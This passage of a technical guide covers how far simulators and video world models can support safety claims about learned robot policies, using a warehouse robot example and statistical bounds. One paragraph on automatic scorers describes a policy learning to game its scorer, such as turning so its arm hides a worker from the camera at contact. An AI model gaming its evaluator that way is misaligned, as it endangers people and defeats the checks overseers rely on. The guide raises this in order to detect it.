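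5. **Run paired trials that played no part in tuning the simulator.** A motorised trolley can carry a foam dummy towards the real robot at 1.6 metres per second. The trials should include the limits of the operating domain, such as top speed with a full load.
6. **Record where the simulator may not be used.** If no paired trial took place on a wet floor, simulated runs on a wet floor cannot support the claim.

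The acceptable error then becomes a safety margin. A simulated run passes only if the robot stops with at least 10 centimetres to spare, because the real gap could be that much smaller.

Measuring each effect separately guards against errors that cancel out. Suppose the real robot takes 0.2 seconds to apply its brakes and then slows at 3 metres per second squared, so it stops from full speed in 67.5 centimetres. A simulator with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking rate of 2.14 metres per second squared would give the same distance, so paired trials at full speed alone would not reveal either error. At half speed, however, the simulated robot would stop about 4 centimetres sooner than the real one.

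### What carries over from cars

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Under the framework in its Regulation No. 171, manufacturers should examine five properties of their simulation software.

| Property | What the manufacturer examines | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it | It calculates braking on dry concrete |
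| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real measurements | It overstates the gap by no more than 10 cm |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Calculating in smaller time steps gives the same result |
| Usability | Whether trained people run it under a controlled process | The testers know that it does not model wet floors |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the assessment within the system's limits | The paired trials cover the loads and speeds in the operating domain |

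A model needs more checking the more its results influence the product and the more badly someone could be hurt if those results are wrong. A brake model would need a full assessment, while a program that only colours the floor for a laser-scanner test might need none. The manufacturer should keep every version of the software that produced certification data. The team should be able to repeat a run exactly, even if the simulator uses random numbers. An assessor may audit the records, test the complete simulator and ask for physical or virtual tests to be repeated.

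The framework consists mostly of recommendations and sets no maximum error. The manufacturer chooses and justifies the threshold, so an assessor has to check whether it suits the decision. A 10-centimetre error is tolerable in a two-metre separation distance, but far too large for an arm that works 20 centimetres from someone's hand.

Newer rules for self-driving cars go further. According to UN News (2026), rules adopted in June require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have them document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. Practice is still developing. The first workshop on applying the rules met on 15 October, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026).

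Robot makers have no equivalent obligation, but they could adopt most of the UNECE framework as it stands. Its example measurements, such as detection rate, speed and the moment braking begins, suit a vehicle that should avoid contact. A robot arm has to handle objects, so its maker would also need to compare simulated and real grip, slip and final object position.

The framework also lets a manufacturer validate the sensor model, the vehicle model and the surroundings separately. Separate validation works for a physics engine, but a world model may have no separate brake model to inspect, because one network predicts the whole scene. The team can then only compare the network's predictions with reality, and has to repeat the comparison after every retraining.

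### Sources of the sim-to-real gap

Each kind of simulator has its own weaknesses. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists friction, visibility, object behaviour, sensor noise and human movement among the things a simulator may simplify. It adds that delays, payload and motor limits can change how real hardware responds to the same model output.

| Source of error | Example in the warehouse | Simulators that handle it badly |
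|---|---|---|
| Friction and contact | A bag of rice slips out of the gripper | World models, which may invent the result, and physics engines when objects are soft or liquid |
| Actuators | A worn brake responds late | Physics engines with idealised motors, and world models trained on robots in good repair |
| Sensor noise | Dust on the lens blurs a worker's outline | Physics engines with simple graphics, reconstructed scenes shown in new lighting, and hardware-in-the-loop tests with overly clean signals |
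| Timing | A camera image arrives a tenth of a second late | Any simulator that pauses its world while the policy computes |
| Human behaviour | A worker lunges to catch a falling box | Reconstructed scenes that replay recorded people, physics engines with scripted people, and world models trained on few near-accidents |

Contact is hard to simulate because tiny differences decide the outcome. A gripper that closes two millimetres too far to the left may push a jar off the shelf instead of picking it up. A physics engine calculates the forces, so engineers can measure a jar's friction and enter it. A world model instead learns from videos what usually happens after a gripper closes, and in most of those videos the gripper may well have lifted the object. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline world models showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. *RoboWorld* (2026), which presents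 a faster world model for testing policies, also names contact between objects as a key limitation.

Timing errors are easier to remove. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the robot's real computer to the simulator, so an overloaded computer falls behind as it would in operation. A team could reasonably use an ordinary simulator to explore many situations, then repeat the ones in which the robot came closest to failing on the real computer.

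Human behaviour is the hardest part of the simulation to check because the team can't let a real robot hit a worker and compare the result with the simulated collision. A foam dummy can take the worker's place, but it doesn't flinch, step backwards or put out a hand. The team can record volunteers moving around a slow robot and give simulated workers the same movements, but staff who have worked beside the robot for six months may pass much closer to it than volunteers do on their first day.

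### Two measures of agreement

Robotics researchers usually compare simulation with reality by testing several policies in both and asking whether the results agree. One common measure is the Pearson correlation. If *x*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*, *y*ᵢ is its simulated success rate, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all policies, the correlation is:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

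It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks at the order of the policies. It comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER. An ordinary rank correlation penalises every swapped pair of neighbours equally, even if the two policies are almost equally good. MMRV weights each mistake by how much the two policies differ in reality:

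1. For each pair of policies, the violation is |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise.
2. For each policy, take its largest violation.
3. Average these over all the policies.

An MMRV of 0 means the simulator ranked every pair of policies correctly. Neither measure shows whether the simulated rates are right, as four invented policies for the warehouse robot illustrate.

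| Policy | Real collisions per 1,000 encounters | Simulated collisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 1 |

The simulator ranks the policies in the right order, with a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, but every collision rate it predicts is a tenth of the real one. A developer who only wanted the best policy would correctly choose D. But if the limit were 5 collisions per 1,000 encounters, all four policies would pass in simulation and fail in the warehouse.

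A simulator can also get an excellent MMRV when its ranking is useless. Suppose another simulator ranks the same four policies in the reverse of their real order. Their real success rates lie between 96% and 99%, so the largest possible violation is 0.03, and the MMRV is only 0.025. A developer who trusted that simulator would choose policy A, which hits four times as many people as D. The negative correlation would show the mistake, which is a good reason to report both measures. MMRV becomes less informative as policies get better, which matters because a robot that is safe enough to sell should rarely fail.

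*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which deals with physics-based simulation, warns that the correlation between simulated and real results is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Comparing only a few policies makes this worse. Four policies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods for each task, so it calculated its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. This gives steadier figures, but a simulator can then improve its correlation by showing which tasks are harder, even if it ranks the methods incorrectly.

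A safety case needs a measure of absolute error. *PiL-World* (2026) reports the difference between real and simulated success rates, and how far a generated video runs before it first shows something obviously made up. Equal totals can hide different failures, as with the synthetic images for the person detector. The warehouse team should therefore compare outcomes trial by trial and separately count the trials in which only the real robot hits the dummy.

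### Google DeepMind's test of a video world model

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, one of the most extensive comparisons of a world model with real robots. The researchers further trained Veo 2, the company's video generator, on recordings of robots so that it could predict what a robot's cameras would record if the robot made a given series of movements.

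A simulated trial began with real images from four cameras, two of them on the robot's wrists. The policy chose the robot's movements for the next second, Veo generated the images that would follow, and the policy used those images to choose again. After eight seconds, a person watched the video and marked it as a success or failure.

The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed tabletop robot. The five tasks included moving grapes into a compartment of a box and putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. They varied the objects' positions, the clutter, the background and the instructions, some of which had typos or were in Spanish. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which they ran both in Veo and on real robots. The whole study, including later tests with altered scenes, used more than 1,600 real trials.

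Veo ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. A developer could therefore use the simulator to choose a policy, but not to measure directly how often that policy would fail.

Low predicted success rates do not make the test conservative about collisions, and neither do low detection scores on synthetic images. A flaw that makes an object vanish from the gripper lowers the predicted success rate, but the same flaw could hide a collision by making a person's hand vanish from the table just before the robot reaches it.

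### Altered scenes

The researchers also tested situations unlike the policies' training data. They used an AI image editor to change a photograph from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo to generate matching views for the other cameras. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could and ran five policies in them.

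Veo predicted that the soft toys would affect the best policy least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects most. The real trials broadly matched this prediction, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. However, these figures come from only four conditions, and with so few, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. An MMRV above zero means that Veo put at least one pair of conditions in the wrong order. If it misordered only one pair, the real success rates of those two conditions differed by 12 percentage points.

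When the researchers compared the five policies, Veo's predictions correlated strongly with the real results, especially for the cloth and the toys. All five did badly with unfamiliar objects, so they were harder to tell apart. The generated videos also helped to explain failures. When the best policy had to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object. An engineer can respond by collecting more examples with new objects.

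### Dangerous behaviour reproduced with props

The safety tests looked for dangers that appear only when the robot acts. The researchers had an AI model select scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the request, and in which the request left room for a dangerous choice. Some scenes had a person in the robot's workspace. The researchers used these scenes rather than instructions such as "pour bleach on the computer", which a filter can reject without running the policy.

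In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand as it took the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors on it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same dangerous ways.

The study's most useful result for a safety case is that simulation exposed faults in a real policy without endangering anyone, and that a small number of physical tests confirmed them. A developer can fix such a fault even if the simulator's estimate of how often it occurs is wrong.

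The tests give much less reason to trust Veo when it predicts that nothing will go wrong. The study shows examples of predicted dangers that the researchers reproduced on the real robot, but it doesn't count the predicted dangers that failed to appear there or the real dangers that Veo missed. To measure how many it misses, researchers would have to take scenes in which the real robot is known to behave dangerously and check whether Veo predicts the danger.

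The study has other limits that matter for the warehouse robot:

- Each trial lasted eight seconds. At 60 jobs an hour, the warehouse robot takes about a minute per job, and a mistake in how it grips a box may not matter until it turns a corner 40 seconds later.
- Veo sometimes invented objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Contact with small objects was a particular problem.
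- People scored every video. Watching a million eight-second videos would take one person more than a year of full-time work.
- In the ordinary tests, the scenes resembled the data used to train both the policies and the simulator. Both could therefore be weak in the same unfamiliar situations.

### How simulators compare with other tests

SIMPLER, an older approach, runs policies trained on real robots in physics-based copies of the real test scenes, with images and controls that engineers tune to match. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's results sometimes matched reality well, such as for opening a drawer. But one policy that often succeeded at moving a toy aubergine to a sink on the real robot did very badly at the same task in simulation. The researchers concluded that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy. The warehouse team may therefore have to repeat its paired trials for each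 new version of the policy, as it does for a retrained detector.

Real tests can also give a poor ranking. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared robot policies in scenes and tasks they chose themselves. Each evaluator ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, then scored their progress and chose the better one. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. To build a reference ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 real trials.

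About 100 of RoboArena's paired comparisons were enough for a good ranking. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks agreed less well with the reference. This result favours RoboArena, because the reference shared its tasks with RoboArena's comparisons but not with the conventional test. Still, if a simulator is checked against a dozen fixed tasks, those tasks may themselves give the wrong ranking.

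RoboArena is a weaker reference for safety. Evaluators preferred policies that got further with a task or moved more swiftly and confidently, but a policy can do both while reaching too close to someone. A trained evaluator also tests new policies and excludes those that might damage a robot, so the ranking omits the policies that a safety simulator most must be able to detect.

Several studies from late 2026 report better world models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested one on six policies from RoboArena's ranking, using 90 matched sessions for each. It reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates and an MMRV of 0.002, both much better than Veo's figures for altered scenes. However, the model received the policy's whole series of actions at the start, whereas in Veo the policy had to react to the generated images. Recorded actions can give a strong hint about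 what happened, as when a robot reaches down for a cup it has dropped. The test therefore supports using the model to predict the results of known movements more than to discover what a policy would do in a new situation.

Other world models tend to overestimate how often policies succeed. *GroundedDream* (2026) let policies react to generated images and found this error in two existing world models. The error was larger for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. The models probably overestimated success because they were trained mainly on successful demonstrations. Manufacturers who want to use a world model for safety tests should therefore train it on failures too, including staged collisions with dummies.

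*DreamTrue* trained its model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, which reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Those estimates are accurate enough to help compare a policy that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds three-quarters of the time, but far too inaccurate to show that the warehouse robot stays within its limit of 1 failure in 10 million encounters.

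A world model can also predict the right number of failures but misidentify their causes. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models on simulated two-armed tasks. The model with the highest correlation for overall success reached 0.597, but its correlation was only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for failures in carrying out a movement. An engineer who used it to decide what to repair could easily work on the wrong part of the robot.

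*GroundedDream*, *DreamTrue* and *WorldFailBench* took their reference results from physics-based simulators, which let researchers run many trials easily and know the exact outcome of each one. But a world model could match such a reference perfectly and still repeat the simulator's errors about friction, so the manufacturer would still need paired trials on the real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a simulator should preserve the risks seen in real trials as well as the ranking and success rates, but its main measure is a correlation of success rates.

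### Errors in automatic scoring

Once a simulator produces more videos than people can watch, developers have to automate the scoring. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers. It finds that judgements that need fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often tend to reveal less about whether the robot did the task.

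A physics engine tracks the position of every object, so a simple rule can detect that the robot's arm touched the worker without interpreting an image. The rule still has to count collisions as well as finished tasks. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

World models produce only images, so a vision-language model often scores the robot's attempts. Such models make serious mistakes. Wan and colleagues cite cases in which a model judged a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. *RoboWorld* found that its automatic scorer was more lenient than people but generally captured the differences between policies. In one comparison, another scoring model rated videos as successes or near-successes when the scene had hardly changed.

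Scorers also do worse on generated video. Wan and colleagues describe a test of the world model GE-Sim 2.0 in which a scorer was eight percentage points less accurate on generated videos than on recordings of the same tasks. The developers of GE-Sim 2.0 attributed the difference to flaws in the generated images. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a scorer validated on real recordings will be as accurate in simulation. Wan and colleagues found that two well-known projects, WorldEval and WorldGym, had never measured their scorers' errors on generated videos.

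Suppose the warehouse team generates a million videos, of which 1,000 show the robot hitting a worker. Its scorer catches 95% of the collisions and wrongly reports a collision in 1% of the other videos. It flags 950 real collisions and 9,990 false ones, which people can tell apart in about 24 hours of viewing. The 50 collisions that the scorer misses are a bigger problem, because they are hidden among 989,060 videos marked as safe. If people checked 10,000 of those at random, they would have a 60% chance of finding no collisions.

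The team therefore has to measure missed collisions directly by giving the scorer a large set of generated videos in which people have already identified every collision. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false successes and false failures separately, along with the number of labelled examples used to calculate each figure. They also recommend measuring how often two people agree on a label, since people can also be unsure what happened when a hand disappears behind the gripper.

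A scorer needs stricter checks if developers also use it to train the policy. Training rewards whatever gets a high score, so the policy may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. For instance, the robot may turn so that its arm hides the worker from the camera at the moment of contact. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the same videos with a panel of other scorers that were not used in training. If the training scorer detects fewer collisions after each round and the panel does not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes rather than to avoid people.

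## What simulated tests can prove about failure rates

With a validated simulator and a reliable scorer, the manufacturer can test far more encounters than its real robots will have before launch. It must then use the results to justify a claim about the real failure rate, which for the illustrative robot must not exceed 1 missed encounter in 10 million. Simulation can supply many of the encounters needed for that claim, but the manufacturer also needs evidence from outside the simulator that simulated tests don't miss failures that would occur in the real world.

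### Real tests alone

Suppose a group of robots works for *n* hours without hitting anyone. If the true rate is λ collisions per hour and collisions are independent, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λ*n*). It falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on λ ≈ 3 / *n*

The 95% means that a robot with a higher collision rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this robot has a 95% probability of being safe enough.

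To support a limit of 10^-6 collisions per hour, the robots must run for 3 million hours without a collision, which would take 20 robots 17 years of continuous running. A single collision raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. If the manufacturer changes the software in response, then strictly speaking the count has to start again.

The test also fails many robots that meet the limit. A robot with a true rate of exactly 10^-6 per hour has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a collision. To have an even chance of passing, a robot needs a true rate of about a quarter of the limit.

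The rule assumes that the hours are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because unreliable software can still be very likely to pass a long test. For example, twenty robots that share one warehouse with the same 30 workers might never encounter a visitor who kneels in an odd place, however many hours they run.

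### Counting failures in simulation

The same rule applies to simulated encounters, which are much cheaper. If the robot completes 30 million without a miss, its simulated failure rate is at most 10^-7 per encounter, with 95% confidence. At a minute per encounter, 1,000 computers would finish in three weeks.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a version of the bound that also covers tests with failures. If *k* of *n* runs fail, the upper bound is the highest failure probability that would still give at least a 5% chance of *k* or fewer failures. This works for any simulator, including a world model, but it assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator matches reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption never quite holds. They show how to widen the bound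 to allow for a sim-to-real gap, but their method needs the size of that gap as an input.

Testing several policies and choosing the best makes it more likely that one that exceeds the failure limit will pass. If a team tests 20 versions whose failure rates are all just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of versions, which here doubles the required number of clean runs to 60 million.

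Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. The random sampling from site logs described earlier is called plain Monte Carlo simulation. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of the estimate after *N* runs is about 1/√(*Np*) times that rate. Reducing the error to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures, so measuring a rate of 10^-7 that precisely takes about a billion runs. The 1,000 computers would need almost two years, and in nearly every run the robot would stop in time.

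### Making dangerous encounters more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then giving each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the robot fails in encounter *x*ᵢ and 0 if it passes, *p* is how often such an encounter occurs in the warehouse, and *q* is how often it occurs in the tests.

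Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a robot's encounters in a warehouse involves a kneeling worker, and the simulated robot fails to detect 1 in 10,000 of those workers but detects everyone else. Its failure rate is 10^-7 per encounter. The team runs 2 million tests and puts a kneeling worker in half of them, so about 100 tests fail. Kneeling workers are 500 times as common in the tests as in the warehouse, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/500) / 2 million, or 10^-7. This estimate is as precise as one from a billion tests in which kneeling workers appear as often as they do in the warehouse.

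The calculated failure rate depends directly on how often workers are assumed to kneel. A log of 10,000 encounters would contain only about ten kneeling workers, so their true share could easily be half or nearly double the estimate. If workers kneel five times as often as the team assumed, the true failure rate is 5 × 10^-7, but the calculation still gives 10^-7 with a small standard error. More simulated runs would shrink that standard error without correcting the estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives the difficulty of modelling the real mix of situations as a reason to keep testing on hardware.

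The method also saves effort only where the team already expects failures. In the example, the robot passes the other million tests, which contain ordinary encounters. By the rule of 3/*n*, its failure rate in ordinary encounters could still be as high as 3 × 10^-6, which is 30 times the whole budget. Importance sampling therefore works well for measuring a known danger, but the team would need about 30 million ordinary runs to rule out an unknown one with a failure rate equal to the budget.

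### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, split the difference between estimates from simulated and real tests into three parts: random error in the simulated tests, random error in the real tests, and the simulator's bias. More testing reduces the random errors, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

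If the bias is stable, a team can estimate it and subtract it. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim:

1. Draw a large number of situations at random from those the robot will face, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in every simulated copy and average the scores.
3. Pick some of the situations at random and run them on the real robot as well.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction.
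5. Add the correction to the average from step 2.
6. Calculate a confidence interval by a method that remains valid for small samples.

Suppose the real robot succeeds in 70% of the paired trials and the simulated one in 60%, so the correction is 10 percentage points. The success rate over all the simulations is 64%, so the estimate for the real robot is 64% + 10% = 74%. This is higher than the 70% measured on hardware because the paired situations were slightly harder than average, at least in simulation.

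This improves on the real trials only if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well enough. Let σ² be the variance of the real scores, and suppose the simulated scores have the same variance. With *n* pairs and a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the variances are:

- real trials alone: σ² / *n*
- SureSim with unlimited simulation: 2(1 − ρ)σ² / *n*

The second is smaller only if ρ is greater than 0.5. With a weaker correlation, subtracting the simulated scores adds more noise than it removes.

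Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They first measured how well a simple policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects and up to 700 more simulated ones, the correlation was 0.72 and the method saved over 25% of the hardware trials. They also tested a general-purpose policy called π0 with objects in four different starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the trials.

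When the researchers dropped the hardest of the four positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing. The simulated results distinguished the hard position from the easier ones but did not predict which of the easier trials would fail. This matters for a safety claim because a robot that is ready for sale has few obviously hard situations left.

The savings also depend on how carefully real trials are paired with simulated ones. To predict each real trial, the researchers averaged 20 simulated trials in which they moved the object within a two-centimetre square. Their extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, although the guarantee assumes that both come from the same distribution.

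The relevant correlation is between simulated and real results on individual trials. A world model can predict averages well without predicting individual results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.983, calculated from the average success of six policies. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports 0.71 over six averages, each from 32 runs of a policy on a task, and its world model tended to overestimate the robot's progress. Neither figure shows whether the simulator fails in the same encounters as the robot.

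### Control variates and later methods

A similar method gives the simulator less influence when it predicts poorly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply every simulated score by a coefficient β before applying the correction, a standard technique called control variates. If *F* is the real score and *G* the simulated one, and there are *n* pairs and *k* further simulations, the best choice is:

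β = *k*/(*k* + *n*) · Cov(*F*, *G*) / Var(*G*)

With unlimited simulation, the variance becomes (1 − ρ²)σ² / *n*, which is never higher than the variance from real trials alone. The table shows each method's variance as a share of the real-trials-only figure, again assuming equal variances and unlimited simulation.

| Correlation between paired trials | SureSim's plain correction | Control variates |
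|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |
| 0.72 | 56% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 200% | 100% |

For recorded drives through intersections, the simulated and real closest distances to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Luo and colleagues used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 further simulations, and cut the variance of their estimate by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives to reach the same precision. For a four-legged robot trying to follow speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%.

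Badithela and colleagues object that Sim2Val's confidence intervals aren't guaranteed to contain the true value at the stated rate in small samples, because the team has to estimate the variance from the same few pairs. When they checked, the intervals could contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew. A manufacturer that wants this guarantee should therefore prefer SureSim, even though its formula looks less efficient.

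Two methods from 2026 do not need pairs of simulated and real trials. One, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to predict the real score from whatever data is available, then corrects its predictions with real trials not used in training. For a block-stacking robot, the model learned from 5,000 simulated runs and predicted success from a photograph of the starting scene. X4Val's largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, came from a driving test in which a detailed simulation replaced real driving.

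Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, count only real trials as evidence. For each possible success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets against that rate on each real trial. If the rate is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The method rejects every rate for which the gambler reaches 20 coins, and the remaining rates form the confidence interval. Simulated results only determine the size of the bets, so a bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't raise its chance of missing the true rate above 5%. The intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, which did not include SureSim, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

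### From average success to rare injuries

All these methods estimate an average, such as how often a robot completes a task. Luo and colleagues say that Sim2Val does not cover rare, severe outcomes, and X4Val leaves them to future work.

If the warehouse team applied SureSim to collisions and had 300 pairs with no collision in either version, the correction would be zero. The estimate would then equal the simulated collision rate, perhaps 10^-8, even though 300 trials without a collision are compatible with a real rate of up to 1%. SureSim's confidence interval would show this uncertainty, so the team must report the interval with the estimate. Sim2Val's formula would be misleading here because identical scores have a measured variance of zero, which would give an interval of zero width.

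The rule of 3/*n* also limits the betting method. A trial without a failure can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate being tested. Reaching 20 coins therefore takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, or 30 million for a rate of 10^-7, however good the simulators are.

### The limit on claims from simulation

The reason is general. Take any encounter in which the real robot fails. The simulated robot either fails in the same encounter or passes it. The real failure probability is the sum of these two cases, and the first cannot be larger than the total probability of a simulated failure. So:

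P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated pass)

The team can make its estimate of the first term as precise as it likes by adding computers. Without other evidence, it can learn about the second term only from paired encounters, and the rule of 3/*n* applies to those too. The times in the table assume five minutes per pair and round-the-clock testing.

| Pairs with no real failure that the simulator missed | 95% upper bound on the second term | Time for one test site |
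|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 285 years |

The real robots would have 30 million encounters in 3 million hours of work, so this route needs at least as many real encounters as testing without a simulator. It needs more because the two terms have to share the budget. If each term gets half, the team needs 60 million pairs.

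A better simulator makes disagreements rarer, but the team still needs the same number of pairs to show that they are rare enough. Each pair also has to come from a separate encounter, and 300 camera images of one worker count as a single encounter. Gao and colleagues ask researchers to define the unit of evaluation clearly when they compare a simulator with real outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues point out that an inaccurate simulator can pass a comparison with a small real sample, because a sample from a very safe system will usually contain no failures. The team has good reason to fix the simulator or question the sample if the simulator fails the comparison, but can conclude much less if it passes.

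Zhao and colleagues work through an example using near misses, which are common enough to count. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. They allow the two rates to differ by two percentage points, and the simulator does not pass until they assume an improved version. That tolerance is 200,000 times the warehouse robot's failure budget. The warehouse team could also count near misses, but it would have to show how they relate to collisions. A robot that never detects a worker does not brake late and hard before hitting them, so counting near misses may not reveal that failure.

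Engineers faced the same problem long before learned policies. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that researchers in the 1990s examined similar targets for civil aviation and concluded that confidence in such a system has to come partly from evidence other than observed safe operation. The bound above uses no knowledge of how the robot and the simulator work internally, so a manufacturer can try to improve on it by using that knowledge.

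### A simpler safety channel

If a safety claim depends on a laser scanner and brakes rather than the learned policy, the simulator and the robot can disagree in far fewer ways, and a safety margin can cover the small errors the team has measured. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a mathematical bound on the difference between a simulator and the real system across the whole range of states, with a stated probability that the bound holds. The team could use such a bound to set the size of the margin.

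Measurements alone do not prove that nothing unusual will happen. Even if 200 braking tests all give distances within a centimetre of each other, a rare condition could double the distance in up to 1.5% of stops. The manufacturer has to rule out such conditions by other means, such as inspecting the brakes, keeping oil off the floor and using failure rates for the parts. It also has to show that the channel's rules are correct, for example by exhaustively checking a small program.

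Some workers are invisible to the scanner, so the robot still depends on its trained detector to find them. Under the earlier split, the detector may miss at most 1 in 200,000 of these workers. Demonstrating that takes 600,000 such encounters without a miss, one-fiftieth of the 30 million needed for the whole robot. The team could use recordings from cameras pushed along the aisles, so no robot would have to drive at anyone. The recordings must show a realistic variety of workers, because repeated images of one person do not count as separate encounters. The calculation also assumes that only 1 worker in 100 is invisible to the scanner, which needs its own evidence.

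### Independent layers

Two layers of protection seem to make a low failure rate much easier to demonstrate. If each layer misses 1 encounter in 3,162 and they fail independently, both miss the same encounter 1 time in 10 million. The team could demonstrate each layer's rate with about 9,500 encounters without a miss.

The team cannot multiply the layers' failure rates if one cause defeats both layers, as in the earlier example of a shared camera. If such a cause, perhaps dust on both sensors, accounts for just 1% of the first layer's misses, the robot fails in about 1 encounter in 316,000, which is 32 times the budgeted rate.

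To check for shared causes directly, the team would have to test the second layer in about 9,500 encounters that the first layer misses. The first layer misses one encounter in 3,162, so collecting that many misses would take about 30 million encounters, the same number as before. Switching the first layer off lets the team test the second one in many encounters, but it does not recreate the dust or glare that would have made the first one fail.

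A manufacturer therefore has to use the design to argue that the two layers fail independently, and search for anything that could disable both. Simulation helps with this search because the team can add dust, glare and power cuts to see what disables both layers, although it will not reveal a shared weakness that nobody has modelled.

### Prior evidence

An assessor may have good reasons to expect a low failure rate before testing begins. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. If the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on details of those probabilities that nobody can justify.

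Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need only a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below the engineering goal". They then use whichever complete set of probabilities fits that statement and gives the worst result. If the prior confidence is θ, the goal is ε, the limit to be demonstrated is *p*, and the robot runs for *n* hours without a failure, the resulting confidence is:

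θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The worst case assumes that a good robot only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, where testing is least likely to expose it.

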